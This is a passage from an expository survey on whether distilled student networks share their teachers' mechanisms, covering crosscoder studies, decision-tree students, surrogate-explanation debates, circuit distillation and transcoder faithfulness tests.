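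The crosscoder may also have made some shared features look unique. Baek and Tegmark used an L1 penalty, a penalty on the total strength of the features, to keep the number of active features small. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses errors that this kind of penalty introduces.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, used a crosscoder without that penalty and included the teacher. They took the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Baek and Tegmark had studied and distilled it further from each of three related teachers, which scored text the student wrote. Each crosscoder covered the teacher and the student before and after this training, so the earlier student served as a control.

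No new features were found in any of the three students. More than 98% of a student's frequently used features changed in frequency by less than 20%. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features, respectively, that were mainly their own, and distillation did not change the students' share of these.

The training mostly adjusted how often the student used features it already had. With one teacher, a feature for "wait" became 35% less frequent in the student, close to the teacher's own rate, which was 34% below the original student's. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" became 42% more frequent, compared with 52% more in the teacher. That teacher was a further-trained version of the same student, so the two had nearly everything in common from the start. With another teacher, distillation barely changed the student's outputs, so there was little internal change to find.

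In a separate experiment with Qwen3 models, Yu and colleagues tested whether such adjustments matter. Training a student on its teacher's written answers before on-policy distillation made it better at mathematics. They calculated how this earlier training had changed the student's features, then added that change to a student that had skipped it, without altering any weights. This raised the second student's accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had the training. Applying the same change to the wrong features did not help.

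These results cover one layer of each model and reveal little about how features connect into circuits. They also don't contradict Baek and Tegmark, because the first distillation from DeepSeek-R1 may have added reasoning features that the later one only adjusted.

### Responses to changed inputs

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, had earlier compared teachers and students without looking inside them. They use "mechanism" to mean the part of the input that a model relies on, such as an object's shape or its background. A model relies on the background if changing the background changes its answer, and a teacher and student share a mechanism if they respond alike to such changes.

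In one experiment, the teacher had learned to decide whether a selected part of a string of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. An easier rule about other bits gave the same answer for some or all of the distillation examples. When the easier rule worked for every example, the students never learned the harder one. When it failed for some examples, they learned the harder rule, but more slowly the more often the easier rule worked. A student can therefore match its teacher's answers on all the distillation data while using a different rule, and the difference appears only on inputs where the two rules disagree.

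Another experiment used images with up to three clues to the correct label: a photograph, a picture of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. When the box was informative in both the teacher's and the student's data, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and neglected the photograph. The teacher had the same bias, but a network trained without the teacher would probably prefer the easy clue too. In some cases, the student learned to use the clothing even though the teacher had never been given that clue. This was possible because the teacher got the right answer from the box, and the clothing matched the box.

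One possible remedy is Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The method adds a penalty for the difference between the two networks' tables:

$$\left\|J_{\text{student}}(x)-J_{\text{teacher}}(x)\right\|^2$$

Suppose the teacher outputs $2x_1$ and the student outputs $2x_2$. They agree on every input whose two numbers are equal, such as (1, 1), where both give 2. But the teacher's Jacobian is (2, 0) and the student's is (0, 2), so the penalty is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. To reduce the penalty, the student has to start using $x_1$. The penalty has a similar effect to distilling on many slightly altered copies of each input.

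Jacobian matching helped simple networks learn the hard rule about bits in fewer steps, provided some examples required that rule. With images, it made students slightly less likely to adopt clues found only in their own data. Wu and colleagues warn against generalising from either dataset.

The method still compares only input-output behaviour, so even a perfect match would not show that the student uses the teacher's circuit.

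### Distillation or inheritance?

Separating the effects of distillation from those of inherited weights would require four small models with the same architecture. Two would start from the teacher's layers and two from random weights. In each pair, one would train on the teacher's outputs and the other on ordinary text. If the teacher's circuits appeared in both models that started from its layers and in neither of the others, inheritance would be the cause. None of the comparisons above includes all four models. *Circuit Distillation* (2025), which studies a method that deliberately aligns internal parts, does at least compare student heads with both matched and unmatched teacher heads, before and after training.

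Until someone runs that experiment, inherited weights are the better explanation for the circuits that DistilGPT2 shares with GPT-2. The shared heads have the same head numbers in both models, and some of the missing parts belong to layers that the developers probably didn't copy. Architecture and training data matter too, since Sun and Toneva found the same algorithm in two Pythia models of very different sizes, neither trained from the other. Further training changes what a student inherits and can make a head more specialised. But DistilGPT2 learned from ordinary text as well as from its teacher, so the teacher may not have caused those changes.

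How much of the teacher's mechanism carries over therefore depends on the task and the student's initial weights. DistilGPT2 kept three important heads for the number-sequence task and much of the computation for the year task, but lost the ability to do the name task. Nobody has yet shown that a language model with random initial weights acquires its teacher's circuits through distillation alone.

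## Whether a smaller description is an explanation

DistilGPT2 has fewer weights than its teacher, but nobody can learn how either model continues a sentence by reading its weights. A student could still be easier to understand than its teacher, and understanding it would have some value even if the teacher worked differently. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how small a network must be before people can understand it, and about whether size is the real obstacle.

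### Why understanding seems to need a short description

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording find that their students come to understand such code, but that even experts don't understand the weights that training produces. They attribute the difference to compactness. A person can take in a short description, vary it and apply it to new problems, and they think that meaningful understanding, at least so far, requires such a description.

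Whether a short description exists depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows such a short set of rules for Go. People have long tried to condense good play into instruction books, mostly without success, because any small set of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal. A network that plays Go well has to reflect that complexity. Much everyday knowledge, such as the fact that children and clowns often hold balloons, doesn't follow from a few rules either.

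Lillicrap and Kording conclude from work on distillation and related methods that nobody can readily compress a network trained on ImageNet to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. They give no accuracy for this figure and mention a study that may be an exception, so it is only a rough guide. At 500 numbers to a page, 100,000 parameters would fill 200 pages, and they stress that people can't understand networks compressed this far either.

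Some researchers prefer to study a network's architecture, objective and learning rule because only these can be described briefly. The rest of what shapes the network's behaviour comes from the training data, which nobody can summarise. This division is less helpful for a student than for its teacher. The student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, so anyone who traces a student's answer back to its training must then ask why the teacher answered as it did.

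The tic-tac-toe example is also weaker evidence about networks than it seems. The three rules describe how to play well, but a network could play just as well by different steps, just as the two programs add up whole numbers by different steps. So a network may have no short description even when its task does.

Lillicrap and Kording say that compactness is necessary for understanding, but they don't claim it is sufficient. Even its necessity is open to doubt, because a professional Go player understands Go by any ordinary standard without having a short set of rules for playing well. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that the player can't pass this understanding on in a compact form, and that scientists need understanding they can communicate. They allow that someone may one day understand an ImageNet network, or prove that nobody can.

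### Understanding as compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin made the much stronger claim that comprehension is compression. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld develops a version of this idea for people. He describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers a few rules and the proof's general plan, and can reconstruct the rest.

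By Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. Which information is useful depends on the context. The fonts in a logic textbook are information about the book, but they don't matter to someone testing a student's logic.

To understand something, a person must also have the representation in their own mind. Wilkenfeld says that someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program doesn't understand much. The owner of a distilled network is in much the same position. She can get the teacher's answers from a smaller file, but the compression has given her nothing she can reason with.

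In *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) extend Wilkenfeld's account to AI systems. By that account, a student that gives the same answers as its teacher from less stored information would understand its subject better than the teacher. Even if it does, that may not help anyone who studies the student. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that models with very many dimensions may contribute less to scientists' understanding because they don't compress information effectively.

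Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, keep the link between understanding and compression but deny that they are the same thing. To understand a subject, they argue, is to have an internal model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes predictions possible, and what one can predict one needn't store separately. Compression is therefore a result of understanding. They express the aim of forming such a model as

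$$\min_M\; L(D\mid M) + \lambda\,L(M)$$

Here $L(M)$ is the length of the model, $L(D\mid M)$ is the length of the extra information needed to recover future observations $D$ from the model, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to keeping the model short. With $\lambda = 1$, the expression is the total length of a two-part code like Alice's.

People have reasons to set $\lambda$ high, because they have to remember a model, work with it in their heads, show others that they understand, and teach what they know. An engineer who distils a network for a phone also wants a short model, but it only has to fit in the phone's memory. Queloz and Beckmann expect "opaque understanding" when accuracy is the main aim. They use the term for understanding that predicts well but is too complex to communicate, and they include today's neural networks in it.

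### Kepler's laws, a zip file and a student

Two examples seem to count against a close link between compression and understanding. A zip program compresses a book without understanding what it is about. A stenographer could shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions by copying them into shorthand, without teaching anyone about the planets. But Johannes Kepler also compressed Brahe's two decades of observations, into three laws of planetary motion, and this greatly advanced understanding.

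Queloz and Beckmann reply that all three compressions depend on recognising some structure. The zip program finds repeated strings and frequent symbols, and researchers have turned a standard file compressor into a crude generator of new data. The stenographer uses patterns in Brahe's notation, while Kepler used patterns in the motion of the planets. Because the same data can be shortened for different reasons, one has to ask which structure a compression captures.

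| | Patterns it uses | What it predicts | Can a person keep it in mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahe's tables | None | Nothing | No |
| Zip file of the tables | Repeated strings, frequent symbols | Similar-looking text, crudely | No |
| Kepler's laws | The planets' orbits | Future positions, from a few observations | Yes |
| Student network | Patterns in the teacher's outputs | The teacher's answers to similar inputs | No |

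The student predicts new cases, as Kepler's laws do, but people can't read it, just as they can't read a zip file. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, the student has captured some structure. Some of this structure may be in the world, such as the resemblance between cars and trucks, and some may be peculiar to the teacher, such as its habitual errors.

Even a student as short as Kepler's laws could describe how its teacher behaves without giving the mechanism. Kepler could predict a planet's position to within a small fraction of a degree, but he couldn't explain why planets move as they do. Isaac Newton did that with his laws of motion and gravitation, which also covered moons and comets. A zip file of the teacher's weights, by contrast, contains the whole mechanism, since unpacking it restores every layer and unit, but nobody could understand the teacher by reading the file.

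A short description is not necessarily an explanation. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives from a single operation, written ↑, which means "not both". In 1917 Jean Nicod reduced the axioms of propositional logic to one, using only this symbol. The system is compact but hard to use. For example, "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

Wilkenfeld says that most people can only memorise such a system. Queloz and Beckmann say that it shortens the model but makes each use of it longer, though they add that discovering it was an advance in understanding logic itself. Both replies depend on what people can do with a description, which the number of bits doesn't measure. Kepler's laws are both short and in a form that an astronomer can apply. Distillation into an ordinary small network makes the description shorter without putting it in a form that people can apply, so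 some researchers have tried other kinds of student models.

### A student in the form of a tree

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) stopped trying to understand what a network's hidden units do and used the network to train a decision tree, whose decisions are easier to follow. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, and each result determines the next test. The last result leads to a leaf, which gives the tree's output.

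Each question in their tree is a filter that works like the linear classifiers Phuong and Lampert studied. It has one weight per pixel, plus a constant, and it outputs the probability of taking the right-hand branch. These gradual decisions make the tree "soft", so an optimiser can adjust all the filters together, as it does the weights of a network. Each leaf holds a set of probabilities for the possible answers, which is also learned in training and is the same for every image.

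The tree classifies an image using only the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. The explanation of the answer is the list of filters on the path to that leaf, with the branch taken at each one. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would have had to include every filter in the tree. Frosst and Hinton chose the less accurate version because its answers were easier to explain.

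They compared trees trained on ordinary labels with trees trained on a mixture of labels and a network's predictions. Connect4 contains board-game positions labelled with the final result, and Letter contains measurements of printed capital letters. The last column gives the possible range for the share of answers on which the distilled tree and its teacher differ, calculated from their accuracies as for the Minitron and Ministral students.

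| Dataset | Tree trained on labels (%) | Distilled tree (%) | Teacher (%) | Answers that may differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 | 2.5 to 4.0 |
| Connect4 | 78.63 | 80.60 | not reported | |
| Letter | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 | 14.9 to 23.1 |

On MNIST, distillation closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. The tree must have matched the network on at least 96% of the test images, but nearly all of these are digits that both classified correctly. The network was wrong on 0.79% of the images, and the figures don't show whether the tree repeated any of those mistakes. On Letter, the tree gave a different answer from its teacher on at least one letter in seven.

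The MNIST tree has eight levels of questions and 255 filters of 784 weights each. That is about 200,000 numbers, twice Lillicrap and Kording's figure for a compressed ImageNet network. The tree is easier to follow despite its size because each answer depends on only eight filters, each of which can be displayed as a picture. In a smaller tree, one filter separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

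Frosst and Hinton didn't test whether people could use the filters to predict the tree's answers. The example of the 3 and the 8 is easy to follow because only two digits remain possible at that point, while a filter near the top has to divide all ten digits into two groups. Lillicrap and Kording cite Frosst and Hinton's work to support their claim that even networks that recognize digits can't easily be made readable. They may be thinking of the whole tree, while Frosst and Hinton may be thinking of a single path through it.

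Frosst and Hinton write that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, and they intend people to use it in the network's place. When people do, explaining the tree's answer explains the decision that was actually made. Frosst and Hinton also learned something about the game from the Connect4 tree, whose first filter separates games played around the edges of the board from games played in the centre. The network may never have made that division.

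### The objection to imperfect copies

A hospital or court might instead keep the network for its decisions and offer the tree as an explanation of them. A simple model used this way is called a surrogate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong". A surrogate that was completely faithful to the original could replace it, so a surrogate worth having alongside the original must differ from it somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

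A second problem, which Rudin considers more important, is that a surrogate can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate based on race could reproduce many of the model's predictions. Its explanation of the model would be false, because changing only a person's recorded race could change the surrogate's prediction but not the model's.

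Rudin believes that something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. According to Rudin, the conclusion didn't follow, because COMPAS itself doesn't seem to be linear. COMPAS could still treat racial groups differently through age and criminal history.

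Some philosophers reply that a false model can still explain. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely use idealisations (deliberate distortions), and tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. *Idealization and Explainable AI* defends simple surrogates, arguing that they leave out features with little causal importance and highlight those that determine the output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) connects the dispute to an older one in the philosophy of science between factivists, who hold that real understanding requires completely true explanations, and non-factivists, who accept that approximate models can provide it.

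The reply works for some surrogates. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, but physicists know this and know roughly when it matters. A surrogate that ignored a model's 50 least important inputs could be useful in the same way, if someone had measured how much those inputs matter. The surrogate based on race wrongly includes a cause that the model doesn't have, yet it still agrees closely with the model. The agreement figure alone therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of surrogate.

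Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions", which seems right for a distilled tree. The tree can accurately summarise what the teacher computes, for example that a certain kind of image usually gets the answer 8. Calling it an explanation suggests that the teacher reaches that answer by applying the same tests as the tree, which nothing in the training ensures.

She prefers to avoid the problem by using an interpretable model from the start. She argues that complex models often have little advantage when the data consist of meaningful measurements. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes was about equally accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the models helped her team find errors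 in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

Images are harder, though Rudin thinks some kinds of interpretability are possible there without a loss of accuracy. Frosst and Hinton's tree was less accurate than the network. But training on the network's predictions made the tree more accurate than training on labels alone, which suggests how distillation could serve Rudin's aim. If people then use the tree instead of the network to make decisions, her objection to surrogates no longer applies.

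### Faithful or readable?

These examples suggest that a student with enough capacity to match a complicated teacher will be as hard to understand as any other network, while one simple enough to understand will give different answers from the teacher.

Rao (2025) proves part of this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. He measures how complex a function is by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Let $f$ be the model's function and $g$ a simpler function offered as an explanation, so that $K(g) < K(f)$. If $g$ gave the same output as $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could be no larger than $K(g)$. This contradicts the assumption, so $g$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input.

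The theorem is correct but rules out less than it may seem to. It concerns the complexity of the function, which can be low even when the network has many weights. A network with a billion weights that had learned only to add two numbers would have an exact explanation one line long. The theorem also doesn't require the difference to be large. If a model follows a simple rule with 50 arbitrary exceptions among a million inputs, the rule alone is right on 99.995% of the inputs.

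Rao also treats a short program as an interpretable one, but the shortest program for a function may be impossible to follow, while a much longer version in clear steps may be easy. The proof does not rule out an explanation that is exact and readable but longer than the shortest program. Lillicrap and Kording describe the practical obstacle. If a task requires a great many unrelated facts, an exact account of it must contain them all, and no format will make it short enough for a person to hold in mind.

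Rao shows that for functions whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, the complexity of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, recording such a function in a table that divides each input's range into ten intervals takes 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Rao's result is about a whole class of functions, and a trained network may be far more regular than the hardest of them.

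A surrogate can ease this conflict by covering fewer inputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can then be both simpler and more faithful, and Rao proves a similar result. For example, the straight line $6x - 9$ closely approximates the curve $x^2$ near $x = 3$. At 3.1 the line gives 9.60 and the curve gives 9.61, but at 10 they give 51 and 100. A local surrogate can show a patient which small changes to a scan would alter the network's answer, as long as nobody applies it to other scans. Frosst and Hinton object that this requires a new surrogate for every region of interest, which their tree was meant to avoid.

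Another way is to use more than the teacher's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that turns certain neural networks into decision trees in polynomial time. It is faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from data or from queries to the network, because it uses the network's internal structure to find the paths of the tree. If a small tree can express what a network has learned, such a student could be both faithful and readable. This doesn't help when no small tree can express the teacher's function, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect of a network that plays Go.

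The dilemma therefore constrains complicated teachers, but it weakens as the teacher's function becomes simpler or the range of inputs narrows.

### What a small student offers

An ordinary small student is still more practical for research, because it has fewer parts to examine and each experiment takes less computing. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and DistilGPT2 has 72, so ablating every possible pair of heads takes 10,296 experiments on the teacher but only 2,556 on the student. With models of many billions of weights, some studies may be feasible only on the student.

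A distilled network may have fewer parts than its teacher, but those parts may not be simpler. Haskins and Adams report that one MLP in DistilGPT2 performs the functions of two in GPT-2. If so, that MLP could be harder to interpret than either of the two in GPT-2. Nobody seems to have measured whether people understand a distilled network better than its teacher, for instance by asking them to predict how an ablation will affect each one.

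The results of such experiments apply to the student and may not hold for the teacher. Someone who studied number sequences only in DistilGPT2 would overestimate how much GPT-2 relies on single heads, and would miss the head GPT-2 has for repeated items. This is not a drawback for a company that runs the student in place of the teacher, since its customers use the student. A researcher who wants to understand GPT-2 can treat the student's circuit as a hypothesis, which may reduce thousands of possible experiments on the teacher to a few.

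## What must be added before a copy explains its teacher

A student's circuit can be better evidence about its teacher if training tied the two networks closely together. Researchers can do this by also training the student on the teacher's internal activity or by copying the teacher one layer at a time. Either way, they still have to test whether the match holds when they change the internals of both models.

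### Training matched heads

*Circuit Distillation* describes a loss that trains a student to match some of the teacher's attention heads as well as its answers. The teacher is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students have 1 billion and 3 billion. In one task, a model reads that the keys are in Box C and the phone is in Box A, then has to say what Box C contains. In the other, which is about false beliefs, Sarah puts her book in a drawer and leaves the room, Tom moves it to a shelf, and the model has to say where Sarah believes it is.

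The researchers first used patching to find the teacher's circuit for each task. With every other head ablated, the circuit for the box task still scored 81%, compared with 85% for the whole teacher. They then had to decide which student head should imitate which teacher head. They ablated the heads one at a time and calculated an impact for each:

$$\Delta_S(s) = P_S - P_S^{-s}, \qquad \Delta_T(t) = P_S - P_T^{-t}$$

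Here $P_S$ is the student's normal accuracy, $P_S^{-s}$ is its accuracy without head $s$, and $P_T^{-t}$ is the teacher's accuracy without head $t$. Each student head is paired with the teacher head whose impact is closest to its own.

Both impacts are measured from the student's normal accuracy, which cancels out when one impact is subtracted from the other. The method therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. Suppose the larger student scores 72% normally and 60% without one of its heads, while the teacher scores 85% normally and 60% without one of its own. The method pairs these heads, although the student loses 12 points and the teacher loses 25. Two heads with very different functions could also affect accuracy equally by chance. The researchers acknowledge that the pairing is heuristic.

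The loss adds a term for each pair:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(s,t)} \big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(s,t)\big)$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a similarity score between 0 and 1. It measures how similar a head's outputs are for each pair of prompts in a batch, then compares the student's similarities with the teacher's. If the teacher's head produces similar outputs for two prompts and a different output for a third, the student's head should too. The heads can have different widths, and CKA ignores any rotation of their outputs.

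| What the student trained on | Boxes, 1B / 3B student (% correct) | Beliefs, 1B / 3B student (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 68 / 72 | 55 / 58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 75 / 78 | 60 / 63 |
| Teacher's probabilities, all weights | 76 / 78 | 61 / 63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 73 / 77 | 59 / 62 |
| The same, plus randomly paired heads | 58 / 63 | 49 / 49 |
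| The same, plus whole layers | 74 / 79 | 59 / 63 |
| The same, plus matched heads | 77 / 82 | 64 / 65 |

Students trained to match the teacher's heads performed best, although this training changed only 11% to 15% of the students' heads. They scored 1 to 4 points higher than students trained on the teacher's probabilities. Pairing heads at random made the students worse than they were before training, so the benefit depends on which heads are paired.

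To check whether the students had also adopted the teacher's method, the researchers measured the CKA of paired heads in the 1-billion-parameter student for the box task, using new prompts. The average had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, while training on answers alone raised it only to 0.41. This is weak evidence that the student adopted the method, because the loss rewards CKA directly.

Two other measurements are more informative because the loss didn't include them. Some of the teacher's heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the right box. In their student counterparts, the share of attention on that object rose from 0.37 to 0.56 after training with matched heads and to 0.44 after training on answers alone. The researchers also used path patching to rank heads by how strongly they affected the answer. The correlation between the rankings of the student's heads and their teacher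 counterparts rose from 0.18 to 0.55 with matched heads and to 0.27 with answers alone.

Training on matched heads therefore seems to have moved the student towards the teacher's way of doing the task. But a correlation of 0.55 still leaves large differences, and two heads can be equally important but pass on different information.

The method requires access to the teacher's weights, a known circuit for the task, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. People can't use it to discover how a teacher works, because they have to find the teacher's circuit first. It produces a student whose workings they understand a little better, for one task at a time.

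### Training on internals for better scores

On-policy mechanism distillation does without a known circuit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPMD*, developed it to improve students' performance in mathematics and programming. It has two stages:

1. With both models' weights fixed, the researchers train a set of maps that add the teacher's internal activity to the student's at chosen layers. They adjust the maps until the combined system's output probabilities come close to the teacher's.
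2. The student writes its own text and learns to reproduce the combined system's internal states without help from the teacher or the maps.

The first stage is needed because a small distance between the teacher's and student's internal states is poor evidence that the rest of the student can use the teacher's states. When Shi and colleagues trained a map only to bring the teacher's states as close as possible to the student's, inserting the mapped states could severely disrupt the student's writing. A map trained for good performance on the task improved the writing.

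In one comparison, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher that specialised in mathematics. With an extra first stage of training, the student's accuracy on 40 competition problems rose from 14.5% to 40.2%, compared with 33.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation. The teacher scored 91.6%. The extra stage doesn't seem to make the method less efficient. With another teacher, the student reached 39.0% after 768 updates, while the ordinary method reached 36.5% after 1,024, and the measured efficiency was still favourable with the first stage included.

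The method does not require the student to follow the teacher's steps. The first stage scores the maps by the outputs they lead to, so any internal states that produce the right outputs are acceptable. The second stage then trains the student to reproduce those states, which may not correspond to any step in the teacher.

Shi and colleagues examined how students solved two selected problems. On one of them, the distilled student took a less direct route, using logarithms, in 11 of 16 attempts. When they copied only layers 8 to 14 of the distilled student into the original student, the resulting model took that route in 9 of 16 attempts, but its accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 81.25% for the fully distilled student. They suggest that choosing a strategy and carrying it out depend partly on different layers. They compared only versions of the student, so the results don't show whether the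 teacher also tends to take that route. They also state that the two cases don't establish causal mechanisms. The "mechanism" in the method's name refers to the internal states used in training, and the evidence for the method is mostly accuracy results.

### Copying one layer at a time

Instead of imitating a whole network, researchers can imitate one MLP at a time with a transcoder. The original MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder takes the same input $x$ and approximates the MLP's output with features that are easier to label:

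$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The TopK step keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Some transcoders limit the number of active features in other ways. Researchers can swap a model's MLPs for transcoders to build a replacement model, then trace how its features affect each other and the answer.

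Training a transcoder is a kind of distillation with a single layer as the teacher, but it isn't compression. A transcoder can have hundreds of thousands of features for that one layer, because the aim is to separate things that the layer packs together.

Copying a model layer by layer rules out many alternative mechanisms, because the replacement model has to produce nearly the right result after every layer. Within a layer, however, the transcoder can still produce the right output using a different mechanism from the original model's.

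Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues discussed this problem in 2025 as one of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires a copy to compute its output in the same way as the original. They used a toy network that computes absolute values. A simplified case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a layer takes three numbers and outputs their absolute values using a separate unit for each, and the input (1, 1, 1) is very common. A transcoder that has to keep few features active can handle this input with a single feature:

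$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)\times(1, 1, 1)$$

Given the input (1, 1, 1), the layer and the feature both output (1, 1, 1). If the first number in the input rises to 1.1, the layer outputs (1.1, 1, 1) but the feature outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The feature has memorised a common case and is not part of the layer's method. Jacobian matching would penalise the feature for responding differently from the layer to small changes in the input.

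In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how well transcoders recover a layer's real parts. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of 8 vectors, one from each active neuron. They then trained a transcoder to imitate the middle layer. It also had 8,192 features with 8 active at a time, so in principle it could have reproduced the layer exactly.

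The transcoder's error was only 1% on a normalised scale, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°. The transcoder therefore reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly using noticeably different vectors. The average gives rarely active neurons the same weight as frequently active ones, so the transcoder may have recovered the frequently active ones better than this figure suggests.

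Transcoders still did better than sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from that output instead of from the layer's input. The autoencoder's average cosine was 0.465. Reproducing the whole step from input to output seems to help, but it isn't enough.

Korznikov and colleagues also distilled the sparse MLP into an ordinary dense one. Each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, so the more compact copy of this readable layer was much harder to read.

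### A good layer copy can be a poor replacement

Researchers can judge a transcoder by how closely it reconstructs the layer's output, or by how little the whole model's answers change when it replaces the layer. These two standards can conflict. Suppose a layer outputs (10, 1), and the later layers use only the second number. A copy that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1, but it can change the model's answer because the second number is wrong. A copy that outputs (7, 1) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the answer unchanged.

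A similar conflict appears in real models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built an alternative to the transcoder by keeping only an MLP's most active neurons and applying a trained linear correction to their combined output. In Google's language model Gemma 3 4B, this alternative kept predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but reconstructed the layers' outputs much less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in other models and concluded that some of the structure transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

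The comparison may favour the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to match the layer's output. It still shows that an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good replacement.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons in what activates them and in what they contribute to the output. In the late layers of Gemma models, these "neuron features" made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's.

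Other kinds of features depended more on the training run. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. But in a transcoder with a million features, only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features were neuron features, so transcoders probably find other stable structure besides neurons.

Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at representing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained it. The text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons. A transcoder may therefore be more useful for finding out what information a layer represents than how it computes its output.

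### Making the same change in both

A proposed match between part of a copy and part of the original becomes much more credible if the same change to both has the same effect. Researchers usually test this by making the same interchange intervention in both models, with a value from input $x'$ inserted into the run on $x$, and comparing the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[d\big(f(x;\,h\leftarrow h(x')),\; g(x;\,k\leftarrow k(x'))\big)\Big]$$

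Here $f$ is the teacher, $g$ is the copy, $h$ is a value inside the teacher, and $k$ is its proposed counterpart in the copy. The formula measures fidelity as before, but after an intervention on both models.

Suppose three programs calculate the total cost of tickets for a group of adults and children who all pay the same price. The teacher counts the people and multiplies by the price. Student P does the same. Student Q calculates the adults' and children's bills separately, then adds them. All three always give the right total.

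Suppose someone suggests that Q's bill for the adults corresponds to the teacher's count of people. To test this, a tester runs both programs on a group of 2 adults and 3 children at a price of 4 each, for a normal total of 20. The tester then replaces Q's bill for the adults and the teacher's count of people with their values for a second group.

| Second group | Teacher, new count | Student P, new count | Student Q, new adults' bill |
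|---|---|---|---|
| 4 adults, 3 children, price 4 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 16 + 12 = 28 |
| 1 adult, 6 children, price 10 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 10 + 12 = 22 |

With the first replacement, all three programs give 28. Q matches the others only because the two groups have the same number of children and pay the same price. The second replacement removes this coincidence, and Q gives 22. A match therefore has to hold for many varied pairs of inputs.

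A more elaborate mapping could still make Q match. The tester could multiply the new count, 7, by the current price, 4, and adjust Q's two bills to add up to 28. But then the mapping does the multiplication that Q never does, so the tester would learn little about Q from the match. Sutter and colleagues identified this problem with complex mappings.

Student P passes both tests, which is good evidence that its count plays the same role as the teacher's. The tests don't cover how either program counts or multiplies, or any inputs beyond the ones someone tried.

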